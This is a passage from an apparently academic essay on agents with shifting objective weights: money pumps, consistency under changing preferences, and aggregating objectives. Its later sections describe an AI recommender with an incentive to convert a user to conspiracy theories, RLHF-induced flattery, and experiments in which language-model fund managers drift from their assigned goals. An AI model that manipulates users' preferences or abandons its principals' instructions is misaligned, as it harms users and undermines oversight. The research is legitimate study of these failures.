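The pure loss counts as a loss only because the agent with X and Y cares about money throughout, even as its weights change. It would rather have X than X minus 2 in all three periods, and so would the user who pays the fees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for a person who changes so thoroughly that no ongoing concerns remain.

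### What foresight changes

In the earlier case where only the final holding counts, a sophisticated agent, meaning one with foresight, refuses the first offer and pays nothing. In the second period, it sees that if it swaps X for Y, it will later pay to swap back and end up with X, having paid 2 in total. By its present weights, that outcome scores 0, while keeping X scores 2.

This defence requires the agent to know that the return offer is coming. If the agent believed it would be left with Y, it would accept, expecting 7. The defence also fails if the trader makes the swap irrevocable.

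Suppose that an agent that takes Y in the second period can never exchange it. The second-period agent will then swap X for Y at a fee of 1, because Y minus 1 scores 7 by its weights and no later trade can reverse the swap. The first-period agent foresees this. By its own weights, Y minus 1 scores only 1, while X scores 8. The trader now offers to withdraw the swap for a payment of 3. The agent accepts, because X minus 3 scores 5, and ends up with X minus 3. It could have kept X for free by refusing both this offer and the later swap, so the outcome is again dominated.

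The trader can charge more for this protection by adding a fee to the threatened swap. If the fee is *f*, the first-period agent will pay up to 6 + *f* to avoid the swap. The threat works only if the second-period agent would accept the swap, so *f* must stay below 6. The price of protection must therefore stay below 12, the same limit as for the naive agent. Foresight protects the agent from the round trip, but a trader who makes the first offer can take just as much by selling protection.

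If value arrives in every period, protection lowers the agent's total score, judged by the weights in force at each time, from 8 + 7 + 2 = 17 to 8 + 2 + 8 − 3 = 15. The first-period agent still wants the protection because it judges all three periods by its own weights, under which the total is 21 with protection and 11 without.

 

People also buy this kind of protection. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people bought coal or alcohol in small amounts at retail, although a larger stock to keep at home would have been cheaper. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* treats this as paying to guard against one's own impulses. The shopkeeper sells a defence against a temptation that exists anyway, whereas the trader with X and Y created the danger and then charged to remove it.

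A sophisticated agent may even throw wealth away when nobody threatens it. Selden and Wei adapt an example that David Laibson and Leeat Yariv published in 2007. In the first period, the agent cares only about $c_3$, its consumption in the third. In the second period, its utility is

$$\ln(c_1 + \alpha c_2 + c_3) + c_2$$

Let all prices be 1, the agent's wealth be 1, and $\alpha$ be one half. If the first-period agent passes on all its wealth, the second-period agent spends it all and leaves nothing for the third period. If it passes on only half, the second-period agent saves all of that half. The first-period agent therefore does better by getting rid of 0.5. It can't spend the 0.5 on itself instead, because $c_1$ also enters the later utility and would lead the second-period agent to spend the rest.

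Laibson and Yariv also proved that in a competitive market, nobody can pump agents with changing tastes if prices are known and fixed and the agents' utility is a sum of separate values for each period. The formula above does not have that form. Fixed prices matter because if X and Y always trade one for one with no fee, an agent that sells X for Y and later reverses the trade has lost nothing. The trader in the example profits by charging more for whichever item the agent currently wants, which is hard to do if the agent can buy elsewhere.

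Paying for protection may not show that the agent is irrational. Arguably, the first-period agent never had the option of keeping X for free, because it could not make its later self refuse the swap. Gustafsson answers this objection for cyclic preferences by pointing out that the agent's own preferences stand in the way. He also rejects a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. He argues that those players want different things, while the agent in his examples wants the same things throughout. An agent with changing weights wants different things at different times, so this argument does not apply to it, and the comparison seems fair.

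### Controlling, predicting and observing the weights

A trader that controls the weights is the most dangerous. It can lower the weight to 0.2, sell the agent Y, restore the weight to 0.8, sell the agent X, and start again. Ten round trips cost a naive agent 20 at fees of 1, and nearly 120 at the highest fees. The trader takes no risk, because it decides when the agent will want each item.

Sellers may have some control of this kind over language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the models' preferences over economic tradeoffs change with the presentation of the options. It also warns that if a model's choices cycle, a counterparty can systematically extract wealth from the person the model acts for. A seller usually writes its own offers, so it chooses how to present them. But to run the cycle with X and Y, it would have to push the model's tradeoff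 one way and then back, by enough to cover its costs.

A trader who can predict the agent's weights but not change them has to wait for them to shift. The trader can still buy X in the second period at a price that looks generous to the agent, knowing that it will sell X at a higher price in the third. A trader who sells protection against a shift must also predict it, since the offer has to come before the weights change. The agent must predict the shift too, because a naive agent sees no danger and would pay nothing.

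A trader who sees only the current weights can collect the same 12 over the three periods as one who knew the sequence beforehand, by offering Y when the weight is 0.2 and X when it is 0.8. But when the trader hands over Y, it doesn't know whether the agent will ever want X back. If the weight stays at 0.2, the agent has bought something it wanted, and the trader is left holding X. Gustafsson similarly dismisses one proposed money pump because the exploiter might have to give something up to get paid.

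Over a long run, a trader may gain nothing from prediction. Lanier and colleagues compare a trader who foresees every price and purchase with one who knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs. Under their assumption of stable random behaviour, both traders' average profit per period converges to the same amount. Suppose that, in a version with X and Y, a coin toss sets the weight to 0.8 or 0.2 in each period. The naive agent's ranking then reverses from one period to the next half the time, and an observant trader can take nearly 6 at each reversal, or nearly 3 per period on average. Knowing the tosses in advance would not raise this average. Foresight is worth more in an episode with only a few changes, because the trader cannot rely on a long-run average.

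### Changes that go one way

Suppose the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and stays there. An agent that starts with X pays 1 to swap it for Y, then keeps Y. Under the new weights, its holdings are worth 7 instead of 2, and the outcome isn't dominated. The trader cannot sell X back, because the agent would now swap Y for X only if it were paid at least 6.

The order of trades matters, though. An agent that starts with Y pays 1 for X while the weight is 0.8, then pays 1 to get Y back after the weight falls. It ends with Y minus 2, which is dominated by keeping Y. The sale of protection also needs only one change, since it doesn't depend on the weight returning to 0.8. So a one-way change can cost an agent money, but a trader can't repeat the round trip or run any other cycle once the weights settle, because the agent then ranks everything by a fixed set of numbers.

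The trader gains no more if the weight falls in many small steps. It can extract at most 12, by selling X at the start, when the agent values it most, and taking it back at the end. The agent can lose much more if its weight repeatedly moves in both directions. If the weight alternates between 0.80 and 0.75, the agent's premium for X alternates between 6 and 5, so a trader can extract up to 1 per round trip, or up to 100 over a hundred round trips. To do this, the trader must pay the agent as well as charge it, and its own costs must be less than 1 per round trip. A trader who only charges fees gets nothing, because the agent prefers X throughout.

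The same limit applies to people who discount the future inconsistently. In the model that Ainslie favours, a reward of size *V* after a delay *D* has a present value of

$$\frac{V}{1 + kD}$$

where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 per day, a person choosing between 5 on one day and 10 three days later prefers the 10 when the smaller reward is more than two days away and the 5 when it is closer. That is a reversal, and experiments have found such reversals in people. Ainslie cites one in which students preferred a short, immediate break from irritating noise to a longer one later, but changed their minds when both breaks were 15 seconds further off. As time passes, however, any given pair of rewards reverses only once. Someone who wanted to exploit the person repeatedly would need a new pair each time.

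### Waste without an adversary

A change of weights can also leave an agent worse off when nobody is trading with it. Suppose X and Y are reports that each take two periods to write, and the agent subtracts 1 from a report's value for each period of work. In the first period, it writes half of X. In the second, its weights favour Y, which it still has time to write in full. Writing Y is worth 8 − 2 = 6 and finishing X is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so it starts on Y. In the third, its weights favour X again, so it finishes X. It has worked for three periods to produce a report that needed two, and the half of Y it wrote is unused.

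That outcome is dominated, just as X minus 2 was, but nobody gained from it. Gustafsson treats giving an exploiter a risk-free gain as a separate worry from making a series of choices that is worse than another. In practice, the size of the loss here depends on how much a period of work happens to use up, while a trader would look for the highest fee the agent would accept. Refusing to deal with suspicious strangers would prevent only the loss to a trader.

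Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, study this sort of waste in naive agents that give extra weight to immediate costs. In one example, the agent counts present costs in full and everything later at half. A project costs 1 now and 4 in the next step, then yields a reward of 7. At the start, the agent values the total cost at 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward at 3.5, so it begins. At the next step, it values the remaining cost at 4 and the reward still at 3.5, so it gives up, having incurred a cost of 1 and received no reward.

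In another of their examples, the agent finishes but takes a route that costs more than necessary, because it counts every cost after the current step at half. One route has steps costing 16, 2 and 2, for a total of 20. Another starts with a step costing 8 and then splits into two branches, with remaining costs of either 8 and 8 or 2 and 16. At the start, the 8, 8, 8 route appears to cost 16 and the 16, 2, 2 route appears to cost 18, so the agent plans to take the first. After one step, the planned branch appears to cost 12 and the other appears to cost 10, so the agent switches and incurs a total cost of 26. Removing the branch it switches to would reduce the total to 24, and removing the whole second route would reduce it to 20. An agent with consistent preferences could never gain from losing options in this way.

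Delay can repeat the loss many times. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a package. Sending it costs *c*, each day of delay costs *x*, and an immediate cost feels *b* times as large as a later one. Waiting until tomorrow looks better whenever

$$(b-1)c > x$$

If *c* is 10, *b* is 1.5 and *x* is 1, the agent waits every day. With a deadline on the thirtieth day, it loses 29 by postponing a job that costs 10. Unlike in a single one-way change, the extra weight always falls on the current day.

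Kleinberg and Oren prove that any task on which such an agent wastes a very large amount relative to the cheapest route must contain a large version of this delay problem. Not every task has that structure, but a trader can create it by selling extensions one day at a time. In the package example, the agent waits only if a day's delay costs less than 5 in total, and the delay itself costs 1. A trader who billed the agent afterwards could therefore charge just under 4 a day, and the agent would owe nearly 116 by the deadline.

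## Which weight changes leave an agent consistent

A change of weights can mean several things, and some of them leave the agent dynamically consistent. Suppose a user tells an assistant halfway through a job that speed now matters more. The user may want the assistant to follow each request for as long as it stands. The message may instead be evidence of what the user wanted all along. The new weights might also follow from the old ones by a fixed rule, because some objectives lose importance faster than others over time. Or the weights may have changed for reasons unrelated to what the user wants.

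### Requests that the agent serves while they last

An agent can treat the user's current request as part of the state, alongside the contracts it has read and the money it has spent. The reward at step *t* is then $w_t \cdot r_t$, and the agent faces an ordinary decision problem over states and weights together. The value of its best policy satisfies

$$V(s,w) = \max_a \big\{\, w \cdot r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s',w')] \,\big\}$$

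where *s'* and *w'* are the next state and the next weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what may happen. When the agent arrives at *s'* and *w'*, it maximises the same function *V* that it used to plan, so it has no reason to abandon the plan. It does need a forecast of the user's requests, which the conditioned network of Abels and colleagues lacks.

The trades between X and Y illustrate this consistency. When each period is scored separately, switching to Y and back scores 22 in total, against 18 for keeping X. By the second period the agent has scored 8 either way, so the remaining totals are 14 and 10. Switching is still ahead by 4, so the agent does what it planned. If only the final holding counts, the agent scores it by the request that will be in force at the end. That request favours X, so the agent refuses to buy Y.

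As with any scoring by later weights, though, the agent may gain by changing the user's request. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this scoring "real-time reward" and test it on a recommender system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the conspiracy content at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Once the content has converted him, he scores them at 100 and −100. Over two steps, showing him the content earns a total of 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy is to convert him.

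They also prove a general result for a user with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon the best policy always causes the change.

A seller could exploit this. Suppose an agent holds X for one period while the user's weight on the first objective is 0.2, so X scores 2. Someone offers to talk the user into a weight of 0.8 for a fee of 5. The agent would then score 8 − 5 = 3 rather than 2, so it pays. It still holds X but is 5 poorer, which is a dominated outcome, even though it has been dynamically consistent throughout. The fault lies in how the agent scores outcomes. Carroll and colleagues find a related problem, which is that real-time reward can favour a different policy from the one that every possible version of the user would call best.

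### Clues to what the user wanted all along

Suppose the user's true weights never change but the agent doesn't know them. Its working weight is an average of the possible values, weighted by their current probabilities.

For example, an agent may believe with probability 0.8 that the user cares only about thoroughness, and with probability 0.2 that the user cares only about speed. Its working weight on thoroughness is therefore 0.8. A user who wants speed always sends a reminder to hurry, while a user who wants thoroughness sends one a sixteenth of the time. The chance of a reminder is 0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. If one arrives, the weight on thoroughness falls to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If none arrives, it rises to 1. The expected new weight is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, the same as the original weight.

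This holds for any agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If $\omega$ is the true weight vector, $D_t$ is the evidence at time *t*, and $w_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega \mid D_t]$ is the working weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1} \mid D_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\omega \mid D_{t+1}] \,\big|\, D_t\big] = \mathbb{E}[\omega \mid D_t] = w_t$$

An agent that expected its weight to be lower tomorrow would already have reason to lower it today.

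It follows that no trader can be certain of taking this agent's money, even if the agent is myopic. Let $\Delta_t$ be what a trade at time *t* adds to each objective, with money as one of them. The agent accepts the trade only if $w_t \cdot \Delta_t$ is at least zero, which means it expects the trade's value under the user's true weights to be at least zero. Averaged over everything the agent might learn, each trade it will accept therefore has an expected value of at least zero from the start, and so does the whole sequence. But a sequence that is certain to return the agent to X with 2 less has an expected value of −2, so the agent cannot accept every trade in it.

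To stay consistent, the agent must draw the right conclusions from everything it sees, including the offer itself. A trader who knows the user better than the agent does may profit if the agent doesn't consider why someone is offering Y now. A trader who can forge the user's reminders may also profit if the agent doesn't allow for forgeries.

The agent can still regret its trades. For example, suppose report X scores 10 for thoroughness, report Y scores 10 for speed, and the agent starts with X. A reminder lowers its weight on thoroughness from 0.8 to 0.2, so it pays to swap X for Y. Later messages raise the weight back to 0.8, and it pays to swap back. It has then paid two fees to end up with the report it started with.

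But nobody could have counted on the weight moving this way. It cannot fall below zero, and from 0.2 its expected value at any later time is 0.2, so the chance that it ever reaches 0.8 is at most 0.2/0.8, or one in four. The same limit applies to a fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The chance of a fall and return is therefore at most one in sixteen, and the chance of ten in a row is at most about one in a trillion.

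A tester can use a log of an agent's weights to check whether the agent is learning about a fixed objective. If the weights swing down and back ten times, the agent was almost certainly not updating correctly on evidence about such an objective. A manager who wants speed every morning and care every afternoon isn't revealing a fixed objective, because the agent could soon predict each swing.

An agent that learns in this way also has nothing to gain by trying to push its estimate of the weight in a convenient direction, because whatever question it asks, its average estimate after the answer equals its current one. It can still gain by learning more. In the example, choosing X at once has an expected score of 8. Waiting to see whether a reminder arrives raises this to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to find out.

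In practice it is hard to tell new information from a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning what people want pick up beliefs, moods and biases along with preferences. They think a change caused only by new beliefs should generally not count as a change of reward function. An agent that scored outcomes by the user's current beliefs could gain by deceiving the user, so they suggest scoring by correct beliefs instead.

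### Objectives that fade at different rates

An agent can also be inconsistent because its weights stay the same. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. The discount factor per day of delay is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. The agent gives both objectives a weight of 1 and adds their values.

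| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. The agent plays, intending to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same four values, so it plays again. It therefore plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis calls this the Procrastinator's Peril.

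The outcome isn't dominated, because no other plan offers as much play. But a trader who controlled access to play could charge the agent just under 0.2 every day, because each day the agent values playing once more at 3.20 and starting work at 3.00, and expects to pay only once.

One might blame the weighted sum and look for a better way to combine the objectives. A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 leaves little room for this. Suppose that the preferences for each objective, and the combined preferences, all meet the standard conditions for expected utility. These require a complete ranking without cycles, and they govern how the ranking extends to gambles. Suppose also that whenever two options are equally good on every objective, the combined preferences rank them equally. Then the combined value must have the form

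$$V_\Sigma = c + \sum_i w_i V_i$$

where *c* and the weights $w_i$ are constants. As Pitis stresses, the same weights must apply in every state and to every plan. The theorem also assumes that all the objectives use the same probabilities.

Pitis then adds dynamic consistency. With the conditions for expected utility, it implies that the combined value of a plan is today's reward plus a single discount factor, $\gamma_\Sigma$, times the combined value from tomorrow on. In the work and play example, this requires $\gamma_\Sigma$ to have two different values. Suppose two plans start with the same action today and offer equally good play from tomorrow, but the value of their later work differs by *D*. Adding up the objectives today gives a difference of $w_{\text{work}} \times 0.9 \times D$, while using the combined discount factor gives $\gamma_\Sigma \times w_{\text{work}} \times D$, so $\gamma_\Sigma$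 must be 0.9. The same calculation for two plans that differ only in their later play gives 0.5, which is a contradiction.

Pitis's impossibility theorem generalises this by showing that no way of combining objectives meets all these conditions if it must work for any set of objectives, give each some influence, and ignore the past. The conflict disappears if all the objectives share one discount factor, as they do for the conditioned network in Minecart. Pitis observes that researchers have often assumed equal discounting without justifying it, although there is no reason to expect, for example, that two partners served by a household robot are equally patient.

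The way out is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies every weight by its own objective's discount factor, relative to the combined one:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

With $\gamma_\Sigma$ set to 1, the weights on play and work fall from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.9 after the first day. On the second day, starting work is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work, as it planned. The difference of 0.02 is the same as the difference between 3.20 and 3.18 in the original table, so the agent compares the two plans on the second day exactly as it did on the first.

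The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective. Pitis calls the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ a normative question and leaves it open, but the choice doesn't affect the example because it scales both weights equally.

Consistency can therefore require weights to change. If the two weights are rescaled to sum to one, the weight on play falls from 0.5 to 0.36 after one day and to below 0.003 after ten. An agent that held its weights at 0.5 would procrastinate. An observer might mistake the changing weights for drift, but the change is completely predictable and the agent needs it to keep to its plan, though predictable changes would be a sign of error in an agent that claimed to be learning about a fixed objective.

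### Groups with unequal patience

Economists found the same conflict in groups of people. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and maximise the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. They therefore plan to wait for the 15 but take the 10 when the day comes, although each alone would be consistent.

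Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members of a group discount differently, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences must either be inconsistent over time or make one member a dictator. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the journal version of their paper, also shows that voting without a dictator leads to intransitive decisions, which can expose a group to the older kind of money pump even if nobody's tastes change.

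Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this proof assumes both consistency and time invariance, which means that the group ranks future options in the same way whatever the date. Without time invariance, a group can be consistent without a dictator if its weights follow the same rule as in Pitis's work. For the couple, the weights after one day are 0.5 on Constantine and 0.8 on Patience. Taking the 10 is then worth 13 and waiting is worth 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35, so they wait.

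The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose payments on behalf of a group whose members discounted differently. Three quarters of the choosers favoured early rewards inconsistently, and under 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But each choice was a single decision between fixed streams of payments. Millner and Heal argue that a real test would give the group the first payment from the chosen stream and then ask the chooser again. This seems right, because a couple who prefer 10 today to 15 tomorrow, but 15 in two days to 10 in one, may still choose to wait for the 15 when tomorrow comes.

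Millner and Heal also prove that the changing weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, counted from a fixed starting date. The weights seem to change only because each day the group considers just the future and measures time from that day.

Two examples from Millner and Heal help to decide when weights ought to follow the rule. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at sixty, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved hers. A planner with constant weights who looked only at the future would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, so Millner and Heal favour consistency in this case. They find constant weights more plausible as a description of successive generations deciding how much oil to extract, since past citizens have no say. An assistant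 that serves one user throughout an episode resembles the planner with the twins, while a system that passes from one group of users to another is closer to the oil case.

### A compromise between early and later preferences

The drawback of full consistency is that the preferences at the first step decide everything that follows. Pitis thinks this is unacceptable over long periods, because people's preferences change and they should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. One remedy is to reset the weights every *N* steps, but in the Procrastinator's Peril the agent would then play every *N* steps.

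Pitis prefers what he calls historical discounting, which mixes the inherited weights with the current ones:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta \left[ y_i \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} \right] + (1-\eta)\, w_i^{\text{now}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the weight the agent carries forward for objective $i$, $w_i^{\text{now}}$ is the weight its current preferences alone would give that objective, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent is fully consistent when $\eta = 1$ and follows its current preferences at every step when $\eta = 0$.

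He tests the rule on an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play. Over the first ten steps, the weight on ordinary play falls from 1 to 0, while the weight on a new objective rises from 0 to 1. The new objective gives a reward of 0.5 for playing after a long enough break and has a discount factor of 0.9. The weight on work stays at 1.

| $\eta$ | Best plan under the rule | Value by the first step's preferences |
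|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
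| 1.00 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At $\eta$ = 0.9, the agent keeps 97% of the best possible value, measured by its original preferences, and still adopts the new preferences after fifteen steps. It loses little by switching because the original preferences give little weight to the distant future.

The last column also limits what a trader could charge the agent for a way to bind its later choices. If each unit of money counts as one unit of value, an agent that foresaw those choices would pay at most 3.200 − 2.635 = 0.565 at the first step when $\eta$ is 0, 0.095 when it is 0.9, and 0.002 when it is 0.98. At least in this example, a small departure from consistency leaves little to exploit.

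### Bare shifts of taste

The agent that loses money on X and Y fits none of these accounts. Its weight on the first objective goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and back, and at each point it judges the final holding by its weights at that moment. An agent serving requests as they come would judge the final holding by the last request. If the agent were learning about a fixed objective, the chance of its weight falling to 0.2 and then returning to 0.8 would be at most one in sixteen. Unequal discounting can't explain the changes either, because fixed discount factors shift the balance between two objectives in only one direction. In the Procrastinator's Peril, for example, the weight on work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 each day.

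Even a small shift of this kind makes the agent inconsistent, because it changes the rate at which the agent would trade X for Y. Whether the agent ever loses anything as a result depends on the offers it receives.

An observer could try to redescribe such an agent as consistent by using a fixed rule to score whole episodes. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such rule, even one that refers to the user's changing preferences, is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem in which the state includes the full history. An agent that maximised that score would be consistent, but somebody first has to choose the rule, which means deciding whose weights count.

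### By whose weights a loss is a loss

In Hammond's example of the potential addict, addiction scores 1.8 lower than abstaining under the person's initial weights and 5.4 higher under his final weights, so whether he has suffered a loss depends on which weights we use. A dominated outcome such as X minus 2 is a loss whichever weights we use, but for all other losses we have to choose a standard, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight.

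If an assistant always uses the initial weights, it seems to have no reason to cause later changes, because they don't count. This also suits a user like Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it to order some. But initial weights can lock in a bad starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those initial weights keeps him one, and pulls him back if he ever loses interest.

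An assistant that judges outcomes by the user's initial weights can still have an incentive to change the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The assistant that does best by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

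A different argument for the current weights, which real-time reward uses, is that the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. The objection is Bob's conversion, which becomes worthwhile after three steps.

People who judge by their final weights have hindsight, and they may know more and have thought longer. But this standard ignores every earlier objection, so under it the system should convert Bob even if it has only one step. Carroll and colleagues liken this standard to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare finished responses. They suggest this may help explain why models flatter their users, since a response can score well by winning over the person who judges it.

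Three of the other standards are meant to limit the system's influence. One scores each step by the weights the user would have had if the system had done nothing, which avoids locking in the starting point. But this standard abandons the goal of helping people improve their preferences, and the system would still push the reluctant poet into poetry. A stricter version uses current weights but allows only policies that leave the user's preferences to develop as they would have without the system. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

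The third is to make the system myopic, so that it cannot plan to benefit later from changing the user. This may fail. For example, clickbait earns a high score immediately but lowers the user's trust afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead would show it, while one that looks further ahead would not. A myopic system is also less capable.

Another option is to pick one set of weights as correct, such as those the user would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. This standard is hard to fault if the choice is right, but the right choice is hard to make. Even after it is made, the best policy may lead the user away from the chosen weights, as it does with the poet.

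Carroll and colleagues propose limiting the system to policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could come to have. They call such policies unambiguously desirable. Among these, the system picks one that it cannot improve under some of those preferences without making it worse under others. The drawback is that the system can be too cautious. In Bob's case, it could only do nothing. An agent holding X for a user whose weight might be 0.8 or 0.2 could not pay 1 to swap it for Y, because the swap is a loss under one of those weights. The agent would be safe from the round trip, but a user who had permanently come to prefer Y would never get it.

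A formula based on the weights alone probably can't settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, yet many people who would object to converting Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

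## Evidence that context shifts the tradeoffs of language model agents

Language model agents often depart from their instructions as a task goes on. Researchers call this goal drift, but it does not always mean that an agent's objective weights have changed. Suppose the contracts assistant starts by reading contracts in full but is skimming by the hundredth. It may now give speed more weight, or it may have lost track of an instruction now a hundred contracts back in its context. It may also have skimmed a few short contracts early on and be repeating what it did then.

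Only the first of these is a change of weights. If the agent has forgotten the instruction, a reminder should correct its behavior. If it is imitating its earlier lapses, deleting the record of the skimmed contracts should correct it. An agent whose tradeoff has changed would be expected to depart from the instruction even when it can state the instruction correctly and has no earlier lapses to copy.

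### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the whole conversation, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, which covered one quarter, the agent read growth forecasts, looked up emissions, and traded stocks. The fast-growing stocks, forecast to grow around 8 to 11% a quarter, all had high emissions, while the clean ones grew by less than 2%, so no purchase served both goals.

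In the pressure condition, which lasted 30 quarters, the agent also received news of rival funds doing better and emails from unhappy investors. These messages contained arguments for the other goal but no instructions to adopt it. Once an agent had drifted, it received articles praising its new direction.

Arike and colleagues measured drift by the share of the available budget that went into stocks matching the assigned goal. If $\phi_b$ is that share in a run without pressure and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run, the drift score is

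$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

When the prompt only named the goal, the agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, scored above 0.9. The agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

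This looks more like a changed tradeoff than forgetting, since the more capable models drifted furthest in the profit condition. The messages also worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing pension funds that depended on its returns. But the weaker prompt doesn't rule out giving the other goal some weight, so an agent might reasonably treat the emails as evidence of what its employer wanted all along. Arike and colleagues tried to prevent this by including occasional messages from management, so that the agent could expect to be told if its instructions had changed. The effect of the stronger prompt suggests that some ambiguity remained.

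A drift score also doesn't directly measure an objective's weight. Under a plain weighted sum, an agent should put its whole budget into one group of stocks, just as the fisherman gathers only wood. An average score of 0.5 would fit a weighted sum if agents switched groups halfway through or if half the runs drifted completely, but it could also come from agents that split every purchase, which would not fit.

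### Imitation after a change of goal

In a second condition, the agent's overall goal was to minimise emissions, but the prompt told it to maximise profits first, until the fund reached $5 billion. The agent had to check the fund's size itself and notice when to switch. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters. The longest version averaged about 91,000 tokens across the models and reached 115,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arike and colleagues then scored the next ten quarters on both the agent's purchases and its failure to sell the high-emission stocks it already held.

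Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, including those with added pressure from investors, and it drifted only slightly in what it failed to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of just 16 quarters. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely correct stocks, but it kept more of the old ones as the first phase grew longer.

Several further tests looked for the cause:

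- **Distance from the instruction.** Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message repeating a single token. Drift was mostly much lower than after a real first phase of the same length, which counts against forgetting.
- **A complicated portfolio.** They kept the agent's holdings but cleared the conversation. Drift in purchases almost disappeared.
- **Earlier behaviour.** They kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples.
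- **Another model's history.** GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a first phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing one written by GPT-4o mini, drifted in its purchases for the first time.

Together, these results point to imitation, although Arike and colleagues call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The random-string test also shows that a high drift score may reveal little about preferences, because an agent that copies random strings cannot place an order and so gets the maximum score without favouring profit over emissions.

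The agents' own accounts do not support a single explanation. At the end of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases of its instructions, including the duty to ignore growth in the second, but then said it was selecting investments purely for financial returns. It had evidently not forgotten the instruction, but the run included both investor pressure and a long history of profit-seeking, and either could have led it to choose this way.

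### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of which reasons at length before acting. GPT-4o-mini served as a comparison. They also changed the measure to

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in stocks matching the goal} - \text{money in the others}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

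This score describes the fund at time *t*. It is 0 if all the money matches the goal and 1 if none does, and it can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself. The earlier score averaged over the whole test period, so it would not clearly show a shift that later reversed.

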